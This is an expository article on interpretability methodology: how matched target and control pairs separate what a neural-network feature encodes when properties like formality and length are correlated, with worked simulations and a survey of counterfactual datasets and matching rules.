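# Matched-pair tests of what learned features encode when properties are correlated

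## What it means for a feature to encode one of two correlated properties

A matched-pair test is a way to find out which property of the input a part of a trained neural network responds to. The tester takes two inputs that share one property and differ in another, and records whether a given number inside the network changes between them, and in which direction. The test is useful because properties tend to occur together in real data. Formal sentences, for instance, are usually longer than informal ones, so a number inside a language model that rises on formal sentences will tend to rise on long ones too. The tester therefore cannot tell from a list of the sentences where the number is highest whether it tracks formality or length.

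### Features, and the tools that produce them

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then transforms that list layer by layer to predict the next token. A latent feature, or feature, is one number that a trained model, or a tool fitted to it, computes for an input. Its value on a particular input is its activation.

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, but neurons in language models are hard to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and showed that a network can store more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. This works when few properties are present at once, though the properties interfere with each other somewhat. If large models do the same, that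 would explain why so many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing: a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard recipe. Call the model's activity at one location h. An encoder computes a longer list of feature activations z = E(h), a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z, and training minimises the average of

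‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, penalises total activation and so pushes most entries of z to zero. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Automated pipelines usually collect the inputs with the highest activations and infer what they have in common. Since an SAE produces activations for each token, anyone studying whole sentences must also reduce many activations to one, for instance by averaging. Summing them would be a mistake in a study of length, because the total tends to grow with the number of tokens whatever the feature encodes.

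To build a probe, the researcher first chooses a property, then labels some inputs for it and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from h. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of h, which is also a feature.

The word "feature" often means more than this. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not firmly commit to any of them, while Barez and colleagues reserve the term for structures that both predict a concept and causally matter to it. Calling a number a feature under the plain definition used above makes no claim yet about what it encodes.

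### Formality and length

Suppose an SAE feature activates most strongly on formal sentences, and a researcher labels it "formality". Formality is the target property, A, which the feature is claimed to encode. Formal sentences also tend to be longer, so length is a correlated property, B, that could explain the feature's behaviour by itself. This problem is called confounding, and it means the feature's activation may rise with A only because B tends to occur with A.

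Formality and sentence length are fairly strongly correlated. Lahiri (2015), in *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature*, had people rate the formality of 7,032 sentences from blogs, news sites and online forums on a scale of 1 to 7. Formality had a rank correlation of 0.55 with length in words and 0.59 with length in characters. "Thanx!" was among the sentences rated least formal, and a 34-word description of the topiary of Baghdad was among those rated very formal.

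The correlation with word count was weaker within each genre, at 0.51 in blogs, 0.42 in forums and 0.34 in news. The pooled figure is higher than all three, which suggests that part of the association comes from differences between genres, so genre is a third property correlated with formality and length. The association is not limited to English. *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024), which documents a collection of formal and informal translations, finds that the formal ones are much longer in every target language. They also score higher on an automatic measure of complexity (11.54 against 4.28), so length is only one of several properties that could be mistaken for formality.

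### Three claims that go by the same name

"This feature encodes formality" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that activations correlate with formality across some set of inputs. Lists of top-activating sentences and a probe's accuracy both support this claim. An experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows how little probe accuracy can establish. It used synthetic text and a representation that lacked the concept of interest but contained a second property. When the two were uncorrelated in the data, a probe for the absent concept scored about 50%, which is chance. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation increased.

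A well-known control can detect probes that memorise their labels, but not probes that rely on a correlated property. Researchers often train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Barez and colleagues take a large difference, called selectivity, as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But random labels are uncorrelated with both length and formality, so a probe that detected formality only through length would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, giving it high selectivity.

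The response claim, which is stronger, is that the activation changes when formality changes and length stays fixed. A matched pair tests this claim. The claim is about how the input affects the feature, not what the feature affects downstream.

The use claim is that the model relies on the feature to produce its output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains why probing cannot establish this. The researcher trains the probe on representations from an already trained model, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's score. He cites an experiment with models trained on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was no help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

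Establishing the use claim requires an intervention on the model, such as steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation and observing the output. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that most SAE features looked specific to one concept on correlational scores, yet steering the best feature for a concept often shifted several others. A matched-pair test cannot establish use because it changes the input and measures the feature's activation, without changing the feature directly.

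A correlation can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A correlation may be enough for this kind of detector, at least as long as it holds for new inputs.

### A feature with a known answer

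With a real feature nobody knows in advance what the test should find, so it helps to have a simulated one. Let A be formality and B length, both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.8. That is higher than in Lahiri's corpus, which makes the problem harder. Let the feature be

f = A + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and is independent of both properties. Length contributes nothing.

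The variance of f is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. Its covariance is 1 with A and 0.8 with B. Dividing these by 1.118 gives correlations of 0.89 with formality and 0.72 with length. The top-activating inputs are no more informative. The 1% of inputs with the highest activations average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in formality and 1.9 above it in length, so a reader would see sentences that are both very formal and very long.

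The problem is worse if the researcher has recorded only length. A different feature, equal to 0.8B plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.78, has the same joint distribution with length as f does. No amount of data on activations and lengths could distinguish the two features, even though f follows formality and the other follows length.

Recording formality as well helps, because its correlation with f is 0.89 and length's is 0.72, but only if formality is measured well. Length is a count with practically no error, whereas formality is a matter of human judgement. The mean ratings from Lahiri's two rounds of annotation correlated at 0.68 overall and at only 0.35 for news. Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.75 with true formality, with errors unrelated to length or to the feature's noise. They will then correlate at 0.67 with f, less than length does, and a researcher who picks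 the property with the highest correlation will call f a length feature.

The general case takes one line of algebra. Let

f = aA + bB + noise,

with A and B standardised as before. The numbers a and b are the feature's actual responses to the two properties. The slope of f on B alone, which is what a researcher gets by plotting activation against length, is the covariance of f and B divided by the variance of B. The variance is 1, the noise drops out, and A and B have a covariance of 0.8, which leaves

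slope of f on B alone = b + 0.8a.

In the running example, a = 1 and b = 0, so the slope is 0.8, all of it due to formality. By the same argument, the slope on A alone is a + 0.8b. Statisticians call the term that comes from the left-out property omitted-variable bias.

In that formula, 0.8 describes the dataset, while a and b describe the feature, so the slope changes with the collection of texts even if the feature stays the same. If we treat Lahiri's rank correlations as ordinary correlations and standardise within each genre, a pure formality feature would have a slope on length of about 0.51 in blogs and 0.34 in news. Its slope would be zero in a collection where formality and length were uncorrelated.

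### Target pairs and control pairs

To recover a and b separately, take two inputs and subtract. The difference in activation is

f₁ − f₂ = a(A₁ − A₂) + b(B₁ − B₂) + (noise₁ − noise₂).

A target pair consists of two inputs matched on B that differ in A. The middle term vanishes and the difference reflects a. A control pair consists of two inputs matched on A that differ in B, which removes the term in a and leaves b. In both cases the quantity of interest is the signed difference: the activation on the member with more of the varied property, minus the activation on the other. (Real pairs rarely match exactly. The largest gap that still counts as a match is the caliper, and whatever gap remains lets a little of the other property back in.)

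The table gives the expected signed difference for four features when the members of a pair differ by one standard deviation in the varied property. All four features have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Feature | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Target pair | Control pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + noise (running example) | 0.89 | 0.72 | +1 | 0 |
| B + noise | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0 | +1 |
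| 0.5A + 0.5B + noise | 0.84 | 0.84 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A − 0.8B + noise | 0.46 | 0 | +1 | −0.8 |

The top two features both correlate substantially with both properties, and the pairs separate them completely. The third feature is entangled, meaning that it responds to both properties when each varies alone. The last feature shows why the sign should be kept. It has no correlation with length because its negative response to length exactly cancels the correlation it gets through formality, so a researcher who screened for confounding by checking correlations would miss the problem. Control pairs show that the feature falls by 0.8 for each standard deviation increase in length.

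These are averages, and a single pair is noisy. The difference between two noise terms has a standard deviation of 0.71, so in the running example the difference in activation is positive for about 92% of target pairs one unit apart and 50% of control pairs. Distinguishing a small response from none therefore requires many pairs and a statistical test.

The test needs both kinds of pair. A rise in activation on target pairs doesn't rule out entanglement, which only control pairs can expose. Target pairs are needed too, because a feature that responds to nothing would also give a flat result on control pairs. Such features are common. According to Barez and colleagues, between 10% and 50% of features in a poorly tuned SAE never or hardly ever activate.

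Lahiri's instructions to his raters include a reasonably good target pair from actual text. Both passages are about the rejection of a book, but in one a publisher writes formally to the author, and in the other the author grumbles to a friend. The formal passage has 46 words and the informal one 42, so they are nearly matched on word count. But the formal passage has two sentences and the informal one five, so anyone worried about sentence length would have to reject the pair. The speaker also differs. A control pair is easier to write. "The committee has rejected the application" and "The committee has rejected the application that your department submitted for the coming year" have much the same register, but the second is more than twice as long.

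### Consistency and restrictiveness

The logic of the two pairs has a precedent in research on disentangled representations, which are learned codes where each number corresponds to one factor behind the data. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two conditions. In its example, a model generates pictures of objects, and one number in its code is meant to control size. Consistency requires that the object's size never changes while that number stays fixed, even if the rest of the code changes. Restrictiveness requires that changing the number alters size and nothing else.

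Both conditions have a version for models that read inputs instead of generating them, which is the relevant one here. Consistency for formality means that the formality feature takes the same value on any two inputs with the same formality, however much they differ otherwise. With only two properties, this is the condition that control pairs test. Restrictiveness for formality means that if two inputs differ only in formality, features assigned to other properties don't change. This condition applies to target pairs, but it constrains the length feature, not the formality feature. Consistency for one set of factors is therefore equivalent to restrictiveness for all the rest, as Shu and colleagues state.

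Neither condition implies the other, but in practice the two were strongly correlated across the paper's 864 models, which were trained on images of simple shapes. The paper attributes this correlation to the models' own biases and considers it a source of confusion in earlier work. Testing a single feature with control pairs checks consistency for that feature, but doesn't show whether other features also encode formality.

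Neither condition requires the formality feature to change when formality does, either. A feature that never changes satisfies consistency. Shu and colleagues rule this case out separately by requiring the learned model to reproduce the distribution of the data, which forces the code to carry information. Someone testing one feature of a finished model has no such guarantee, so they need the feature to rise on target pairs to show that it carries information.

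Two parts of this work apply directly here. Checking the conditions requires only pairs known to share a property, not its numerical value, which is convenient for formality, for example. The definitions also remain valid when the factors are correlated, because they fix one factor and resample the others given its value.

The paper's graded score is less safe to use here. It is 1 minus a ratio, the average squared difference in activation between inputs that share the factor divided by the average squared difference between inputs drawn at random. In the running example, f scores 0.80 as a formality feature and falls short of 1 only because of noise. The pure length feature, B + noise, scores 0.51 as a formality feature, although it does not respond to formality at all. When the correlation is 0.8, two inputs with equal formality tend to have similar lengths, so the length feature's activation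 differs little between them. In this example the score equals the squared correlation of the feature with formality, so it supports only the correlation claim. Signed differences per unit of length avoid this problem because, on control pairs, they average 0 for f and 1 for the length feature, whatever the correlation in the data.

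## How matched pairs are made

Those averages of 0 and 1 hold only if the members of each control pair have the same formality. This is true by construction in a simulation, but with real sentences someone has to find or write each pair. Sentences have many properties besides the two under test, and every way of making pairs keeps some of these fixed and lets others vary.

Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from research on explaining the outputs of text classifiers. Researchers there want a counterfactual, the text as it would have been if one property had been different. Nobody can observe that text, so they approximate it. They then measure how the classifier's output differs between the original text and the approximation, but the same pairs can be used to measure how a feature's activation differs.

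### Pairs found in existing data

The easiest source of matched pairs is existing text. In a collection labeled for both properties, a researcher can look for a formal sentence and an informal one whose lengths differ by no more than the caliper. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) describes two versions of this approach. One compares five-star reviews with one-star reviews. The other compares top-ranked Reddit comments with random comments on the same post, which holds much of the topic fixed without topic labels.

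Both sentences in a found pair are natural text, so neither contains artifacts from being edited to make the pair. But the search can match sentences only on labelled properties. A formal sentence and an informal one may both have 20 words, yet one may come from a news site and the other from a forum. Unlabelled differences that are unrelated to formality add noise that averages out over many pairs, but differences correlated with formality, such as genre, bias the result however many pairs there are.

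Good matches can also be scarce. In the running example, where formality and length correlate at 0.8, only about 10% of sentences are both more formal and shorter than average.

### Human edits

A person can create the second text of a pair by changing one property of the first, instead of searching for a match. For *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit was meant to make the review positive or negative about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise), or remove any sign of that aspect, while keeping everything else constant. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

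In 99% of edits the majority label for the property meant to change matched the goal, but an edit can change other things too. One editor who had to make the noise level negative turned "a HOTEL restaurant" into "an extremely loud restaurant", which removed the mention of the hotel. Another pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, and the majority labels agree. Yet the star rating goes from 1 to 5, whereas removing negative ambiance raised the rating by only 0.91 on average. A feature that responded to this pair could easily be tracking general enthusiasm.

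Many of the edits were also large. Abraham and colleagues divided the number of changed characters by the length of the longer text, and the distribution of this ratio had peaks near 0.28 and 0.77. Removing an aspect often means deleting words, so anyone using these pairs to study a property correlated with length would first have to check word counts.

Workers earned 25 cents per edit, or roughly $3,200 for the whole dataset. They earned 35 cents for rating ten texts, so five ratings of one text cost 17.5 cents. Checking a text therefore cost 70% as much as writing it, not counting the separate payments for aspect labels.

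In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same reviews to compare human edits with found pairs. They trained models to predict how a classifier's output would change if one aspect of a review were different, using either 19,684 pairs from human edits or 74,574 pairs of reviews sampled so that their labels differed on only one aspect. For a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, the simpler of their two methods had an error of 0.45 after training on the edits and 0.63 after training on the sampled pairs. The best earlier method, which used no such pairs, had an error of 0.74.

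The sampled pairs helped, but less than the edits did, even though there were nearly four times as many of them. The comparison somewhat favours the edits, because the reference answers were also human edits from CEBaB. The sampled set also provides less evidence than 74,574 independent pairs would, because the training data contained at most 11,728 texts and each must have appeared in many pairs.

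### Rewrites by a language model

A language model can do the editing for much less money. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a CEBaB review and told it which other aspects to keep.

The list of properties to hold fixed should include confounders. A property that changes as a consequence of the edited one belongs on the list only if the researcher wants the edit's direct effect, excluding any effect that passes through that property. Matched-pair tests are always meant to measure the direct effect, so the instruction for a formality rewrite should say to keep the length the same, even if formal writing naturally runs longer.

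Gat and colleagues then compared rewriting with matching, in which an algorithm picks the most suitable existing review. They estimated the effect of each change on a classifier's output and measured how far that estimate was from the effect of a human edit of the same review. The table gives the average of this error over 24 kinds of change, five classifiers and three distance measures.

| How the second text was obtained | One text | Average of ten texts |
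|---|---|---|
| Any review with the new value of the changed aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| A review that also matches on the other aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Best match in a purpose-trained similarity space | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, with three worked examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| A small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Matching on the four labels was only slightly better than taking any review with the right value of the changed aspect, which suggests that the labels leave out a lot. The trained matcher did better, and was limited mainly by how few close matches the pool contained. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool of about 730 reviews, the matcher's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09, so it could recognise a close match when there was one. Matching was also up to 1,000 times faster than generating text.

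A rewrite meant to change one property can also change others, which these averages hide. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how much reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, respond to a property such as positive sentiment. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when it rewrote a text, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing originals with rewrites would then attribute the effect of the corrected typos to sentiment.

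Reber and colleagues correct for unintended changes by rewriting each text twice. If the original is negative, the model rewrites it as positive, then rewrites that version as negative, and the researcher compares only the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so spelling does not contribute to the difference between them. Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives an unbiased estimate if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the target property.

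The first assumption is doubtful for formality and length. If a rewriter adds 0.8 standard deviations of length for each standard deviation of formality, as in the running example, the pure length feature, B + noise, rises by 0.8 on these supposed target pairs. Rewriting twice cancels the effect of typo correction, because the model corrects typos in both rewrites, but it does not cancel the change in length. The second rewrite makes the text shorter again, so the two rewrites still differ by 0.8. To control length, the researcher has to specify a word count and check it.

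The double rewrite is still a useful diagnostic. If only the target property changed, reversing the change should restore the original scores. When Reber and colleagues tried this with sentiment on a set of assistant conversations, the distribution of rewards shifted noticeably. The same check would work with a feature's activations.

### Templates and synthetic generators

To make matched pairs from a template, the researcher writes a sentence frame and swaps single words in it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses prompts built this way to study subject-verb agreement. In an invented example, "The report beside the lamps", the next word should be "is". Changing "report" to "reports" makes the required verb "are", but changing "lamps" to "lamp" does not change the verb because "lamps" is a distractor, a noun that is not the subject.

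Changing the subject's number (singular or plural) gives a target pair, and changing the distractor's number gives a control pair. A feature that responds to any plural noun would activate more strongly on the plural version in both pairs.

Delisle and Tan combined ten templates, 40 subjects and 20 distractors, with each noun in singular and plural form, to make 32,000 prompts (10 × 40 × 20 × 2 × 2). They kept examples with the same number of tokens and with corresponding words at the same positions. This lets researchers compare an SAE's activations position by position, and neither length nor word order can explain a difference. They also used one set of templates and words to choose features and another to test them, so a feature tied to a few nouns would be unlikely to do well on the test.

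They used the prompts to intervene on models by copying the activations of five features from one prompt into another. An edit counted as a success if copying from the prompt with the changed subject switched the preferred verb and copying from the control prompt did not. Copying randomly chosen features left the verb unchanged on every control prompt in all five models, but it also never switched the verb when the subject had changed.

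Templates hold nearly everything fixed and take very little effort per pair, but they cover a narrow range of text. Ten sentence frames are a small sample of English, and requiring equal token counts probably favours common nouns. Plural nouns also tend to end in "s", so a target pair changes spelling along with grammatical number. Many properties can't be changed by swapping the word in one slot. Formality is often spread over a whole sentence, and a control pair for length cannot keep the number of tokens equal.

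A synthetic generator is more flexible. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use equations to determine the properties of an imaginary person or case. Each property depends on certain others plus random noise. A language model turns the values into a text, such as a CV, using a sample text and an author persona to vary the writing. To make a counterfactual, they change one property, recompute whatever depends on it, and run the language model again, keeping the noise, sample text and persona the same. The model's sampling temperature is zero, so identical inputs should give identical texts.

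Toker and colleagues object that human edits only approximate the effect of changing a property in the process that produced the text. Their own counterfactuals are exact with respect to the generator, but they are not necessarily matched pairs. If the equations make length depend on formality, an intervention on formality also changes length. Properties missing from the equations can change too, because a different instruction may lead the language model to phrase the whole text differently.

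Their benchmark also provides a newer comparison of rewriting and matching, in which the ranking is reversed. Matching did best overall when it used the internal representations of a model fine-tuned on the dataset. In the study by Gat and colleagues, the closest equivalent, a sentence encoder fine-tuned to predict star ratings, had an error of 0.66, no better than picking at random. Differences in the reference answers may explain some of this reversal. A model's edit of a review will resemble a human's edit of the same review, whereas a counterfactual from the generator is a newly written text in which several properties may have changed. It is too early to call either method better in general.

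### Crossing the two properties

A researcher who controls the generator can set both properties directly and fill every combination. This is a crossed design. With two levels of formality and two of length it has four cells:

| | Short (6 words) | Long (14 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The committee has rejected the application | The committee has rejected the application that your department submitted for the coming year |
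| Informal | They've said no to the application | They've said no to the application your lot sent in for the coming year |

The two texts in each column form a target pair, and the two in each row form a control pair, so four texts give two pairs of each kind. Comparing the two target pairs shows whether the feature responds equally to formality in short and long sentences.

If every cell has the same number of texts, formality and length are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the slope of f on length alone is b.

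The agreement prompts have this structure, with 8,000 sets of four before the filter for token length. CEBaB comes close. For a feature that supposedly encodes opinions of the food, its 898 pairs that switch food between negative and positive are target pairs, and the 851 that do the same for service are control pairs. But each edit changes one aspect of an original review, so the text with both aspects changed is usually missing.

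Other datasets include contrasting pairs but no controls. *CE-Bench* (2025) evaluates SAEs with pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. It averages each feature's activations over each story and takes the largest absolute difference across features. The shared subject removes one source of variation, but a feature could get a high score by responding to anything else that differs between the stories. The absolute value also discards the direction of the difference.

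### Checking the pairs

People who did not make the pairs should rate the texts, regardless of how the pairs were made. Each rater sees one text at a time, in random order, without knowing which text it is paired with, whether it is an original or an edit, or what the edit was supposed to do. Someone who sees both versions side by side can guess the intended change and may rate accordingly.

The raters score A, B and fluency separately, while length is simply counted. They score fluency because a clumsy edit may activate features that respond to odd wording. A pair is usable if A differs in the intended direction, B matches within the caliper and the two texts are about equally fluent. The researcher should fix these rules before looking at any activations, to avoid the temptation to fault pairs because their results are unwelcome.

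It is hard to keep editors from validating their own texts. In CEBaB, workers did this in 642 cases, though removing those labels changed the majority label in only 24 cases.

Classifiers can do some of the rating. Gat and colleagues used them to discard rewrites that changed an aspect other than the intended one. But a formality classifier trained on ordinary text may itself rely on length, and could then approve a "target pair" whose members differ only in length. At least a sample of pairs therefore needs human labels. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* recommends human annotation for checking rewrites, although its own check was a manual inspection.

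Raters can also miss a property that nobody asked them about. In the table of four sentences, the word counts match exactly, but "the committee" has become "they", so the informal versions are less specific as well as less formal. If specificity is a plausible rival explanation, raters need to rate it too, or the sentences need rewriting.

Finally, the ratings need to be averaged over the whole set, because a gap too small to notice in one pair can matter over a hundred. Suppose the formal member is longer by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The pure length feature would then have a mean signed difference of 0.2 on target pairs. The noise in one difference has a standard deviation of 0.71, so if the gap is the same in every pair, the standard error over 100 pairs is 0.071. The spurious response is nearly three standard errors from zero, so a feature that ignores formality would appear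 to encode it.

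## Choosing what to match on and how closely

A leftover gap of 0.2 standard deviations in length may only mean the researcher matched on length too loosely. A gap in an unmatched property is harder to fix, because matching more closely on length won't necessarily shrink it. The researcher therefore has to choose which properties to match on before deciding how closely to match them.

### Which properties to match

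A property that differs systematically between the formal and informal members biases target pairs only if the feature responds to it. We usually don't know whether it does, since that is the kind of thing the test is meant to find out. It is therefore safer to match on every correlated property that could plausibly drive the feature.

Research on estimating the effects of treatments and policies has a similar rule. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, suggest matching on any variable known to affect either the treatment or the outcome. In a feature test, the treatment is the property that differs within a pair, and the outcome is the feature's activation.

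For formality, the list of properties to match on might contain length, genre, topic and specificity. Each added property reduces the number of pairs. If each caliper keeps 30% of the candidates and the gaps on different properties are unrelated, two calipers keep 9% and three keep less than 3%. Properties with no obvious way of affecting the feature are better left off the list and checked afterwards.

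### Properties that should not be matched

Matching on a consequence of A can remove the effect the test is meant to measure. For example, formal writers use fewer contractions and less slang, and a feature can detect formality only through cues like these. Suppose half of a feature's response to formality comes through contractions. Target pairs matched on contractions would then show a signed difference of 0.5 where the full response is 1. If the whole response came through contractions, the difference would be 0, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the feature does not respond to formality.

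Length is partly a consequence of formality, but target pairs still have to match on length because the test is meant to measure the direct effect of formality. Contractions are part of what makes a sentence informal, but if someone suspects that the feature detects only contractions, they become a rival explanation. The test then needs some pairs that hold contractions fixed and others that vary only contractions. The list of properties to match on depends on the claim being tested, so it makes sense to write both down together.

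Matching on something that depends on both formality and another property causes a different error. Suppose raters score how professional each sentence sounds, and this score equals formality plus specificity. If two sentences have the same score and one is more formal by 1, it must be less specific by 1. Matching on the score therefore creates a difference in specificity, even if formality and specificity were unrelated in the original data. A feature that responds to specificity would then have a lower activation on the more formal sentence in each of these target pairs.

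Matching on the feature under test is circular. In the running example, target pairs one unit apart in formality have an average signed activation difference of 1. If the researcher keeps only the pairs whose activations differ by less than 0.5, the average drops to 0.15.

A researcher looking for similar sentences might accidentally match on the feature's own activation by picking pairs with similar internal activity, h. The feature is computed from h, so pairs with nearly identical h have nearly identical activations. Matching on a fine-tuned model's internal representations, as Toker and colleagues did, is reasonable for explaining a classifier's output, but it would be circular for testing a feature of that same model. A representation from an unrelated model is safer, although it may also encode formality, in which case the closest matches will tend to be equally formal and therefore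 useless as target pairs.

Matching on counts and human ratings is generally better. King and Nielsen report that scholars who study matching all advise against looking at the outcome while matching.

### Rules for what counts as a match

Let x be the list of properties to hold fixed, such as formality and specificity for a control pair. The property being varied is not in x.

Exact matching requires x₁ = x₂, which suits categories such as genre and counts such as the number of words. It rarely works for long lists of properties, because many inputs will have no exact counterpart.

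A caliper allows the two members of a pair to differ slightly on a matched property. For control pairs matched on formality alone, the rule is |A₁ − A₂| ≤ c. With several properties, the researcher can set a caliper for each and require a pair to satisfy all of them.

Mahalanobis distance combines the gaps into one number:

D = √((x₁ − x₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂)),

where S is the covariance matrix of the properties. A pair matches if D is below some limit. Dividing by S puts the properties on a common scale and allows for correlations between them, with results that are not always welcome. Suppose formality and specificity correlate at 0.5, and two sentences differ by half a standard deviation in each. D is 0.58 if one sentence is higher on both, and 1 if each sentence is higher on one. But a feature that rises with both properties would be disturbed more by the pair with the smaller D, because there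 the two gaps push its activation the same way. King and Nielsen recommend scaling variables by their importance to the outcome, and note that ordinary Euclidean distance makes this easier.

Coarsened exact matching cuts each property into bins, then matches exactly on the bins. The procedure is:

1. Choose cut-points for each property, such as low, middle and high formality.
2. Sort the inputs into cells, so that everything in one cell has the same bin on every property.
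3. Drop any cell that doesn't contain inputs from both sides, for example both long and short sentences.
4. Compare the two sides within each remaining cell, and average over cells.

Natural breakpoints make good cut-points. The disadvantage of binning is that two almost identical sentences cannot match if a cut-point falls between them, while two sentences at opposite ends of a wide bin can.

A propensity score is the probability that an input belongs to one side, given its other properties. For control pairs made of long and short sentences, it is the probability that a sentence is long given x. Researchers usually estimate it with logistic regression,

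e(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …))),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are now the separate properties in the list. They then match sentences with similar values of e(x). This reduces any number of properties to one.

All of these rules can leave several acceptable partners for an input. *Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching* (Jann, 2017) describes the usual ways to choose among them. Pair matching gives each input the closest partner not already used, while nearest-neighbour matching can use the same partner many times. Reusing partners gives closer matches, but the pairs are then no longer independent.

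### A caliper of 0.5 in the running example

With the correlation of 0.8, we can write formality as

A = 0.8B + 0.6e,

where e is standard normal and unrelated to length. Now take candidate control pairs whose members are exactly one standard deviation apart in length. The gap in formality between the longer sentence and the shorter one is

A₁ − A₂ = 0.8 + 0.6(e₁ − e₂).

The gap has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.85. A caliper of 0.5 keeps only candidates whose gap lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is 30% of them. Their average gap is still 0.09.

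The leftover gaps don't cancel, even though the caliper's limit is the same in both directions. Before matching, the gaps are centred on 0.8, which is above the caliper's entire range, so higher values within that range are more common than lower ones. Gaps near +0.5 are about three times as common as gaps near −0.5, and the longer sentence is the more formal one in 63% of surviving pairs. On average, the leftover gap therefore has the same sign as the original correlation.

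The formality feature f therefore has an average signed difference of 0.09 on these control pairs, when it should be 0. The table shows results for other calipers, starting from 1,000 independent candidate pairs.

| Caliper on formality | Pairs kept | Average gap in formality (bias for f) | Standard error for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.035 |
| 1.0 | 576 | 0.29 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 299 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
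| 0.25 | 150 | 0.023 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.004 | 0.091 |

At a caliper of 0.5 the bias is two standard errors, enough for a careless researcher to report that f responds to length. Collecting more pairs at the same caliper makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks but the bias doesn't. With 3,000 surviving pairs, the bias would be more than six standard errors.

For narrow calipers, the bias is approximately 0.37c², where c is the caliper width, so halving the width cuts the bias to about a quarter. It also roughly halves the number of pairs. A caliper of 0.25 has the smallest total error in the table, at 0.063, where total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. With 10,000 candidates, calipers of 0.25 and 0.1 would be about equally good, with a total error of 0.03. In general, the more candidates there are, the narrower the caliper should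 be.

Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, cites evidence that a common rule of thumb, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations on the log-odds of the propensity score, can remove over 90% of confounding bias. In the running example, a caliper of 0.5 on formality itself removes 89% of the original gap, and one of 0.2 removes 98% while keeping 12% of the candidates. But removing a high percentage of the gap guarantees little when the original gap is large or there are many pairs.

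The researcher can also reduce the bias without narrowing the caliper. In about 110 of the 299 pairs that remain at a caliper of 0.5, the shorter sentence is more formal. The researcher can keep those, match each with a pair whose gap is the same size in the other direction, and discard the rest. This leaves around 220 pairs with an average gap near zero and a standard error of about 0.05. This method assumes that opposite gaps have opposite effects on the feature, which is true of f but might not be true of a real feature. Alternatively, the researcher can correct for the remaining gap in the analysis.

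The same figures apply to target pairs with a caliper on length, although the researcher can often remove that gap by matching word counts exactly. Control pairs can still differ in formality even when their formality ratings are equal.

### Matching pairs and matching groups

The 220 balanced pairs agree in formality on average, but a typical pair still has a gap of about 0.2. A researcher can go further and match whole distributions rather than individual pairs, for example by selecting long and short sentences so that both groups have the same histogram of formality. One study of language models described later similarly matches the distributions of its prompt lengths.

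Matching the distributions is enough to remove formality's contribution to the average difference between the groups, but not its contribution to the difference within each pair. Suppose formality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the researcher pairs long and short sentences at random. The signed difference in f then has a variance of 2.5, compared with 0.5 for exactly matched pairs, so the test needs five times as many pairs for the same precision. Reading individual pairs also becomes uninformative, since a large difference could come from formality.

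King and Nielsen's central objection to propensity scores is that matching on them approximates a completely randomised experiment, whereas matching on the properties themselves approximates a fully blocked one. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher groups identical units and then randomises within each group, so the two sides match exactly on every recorded property. In a completely randomised experiment, they match only on average. The blocked design is therefore more precise, and in one dataset King and Nielsen cite, the standard errors of the two designs differed by as much as a factor of six.

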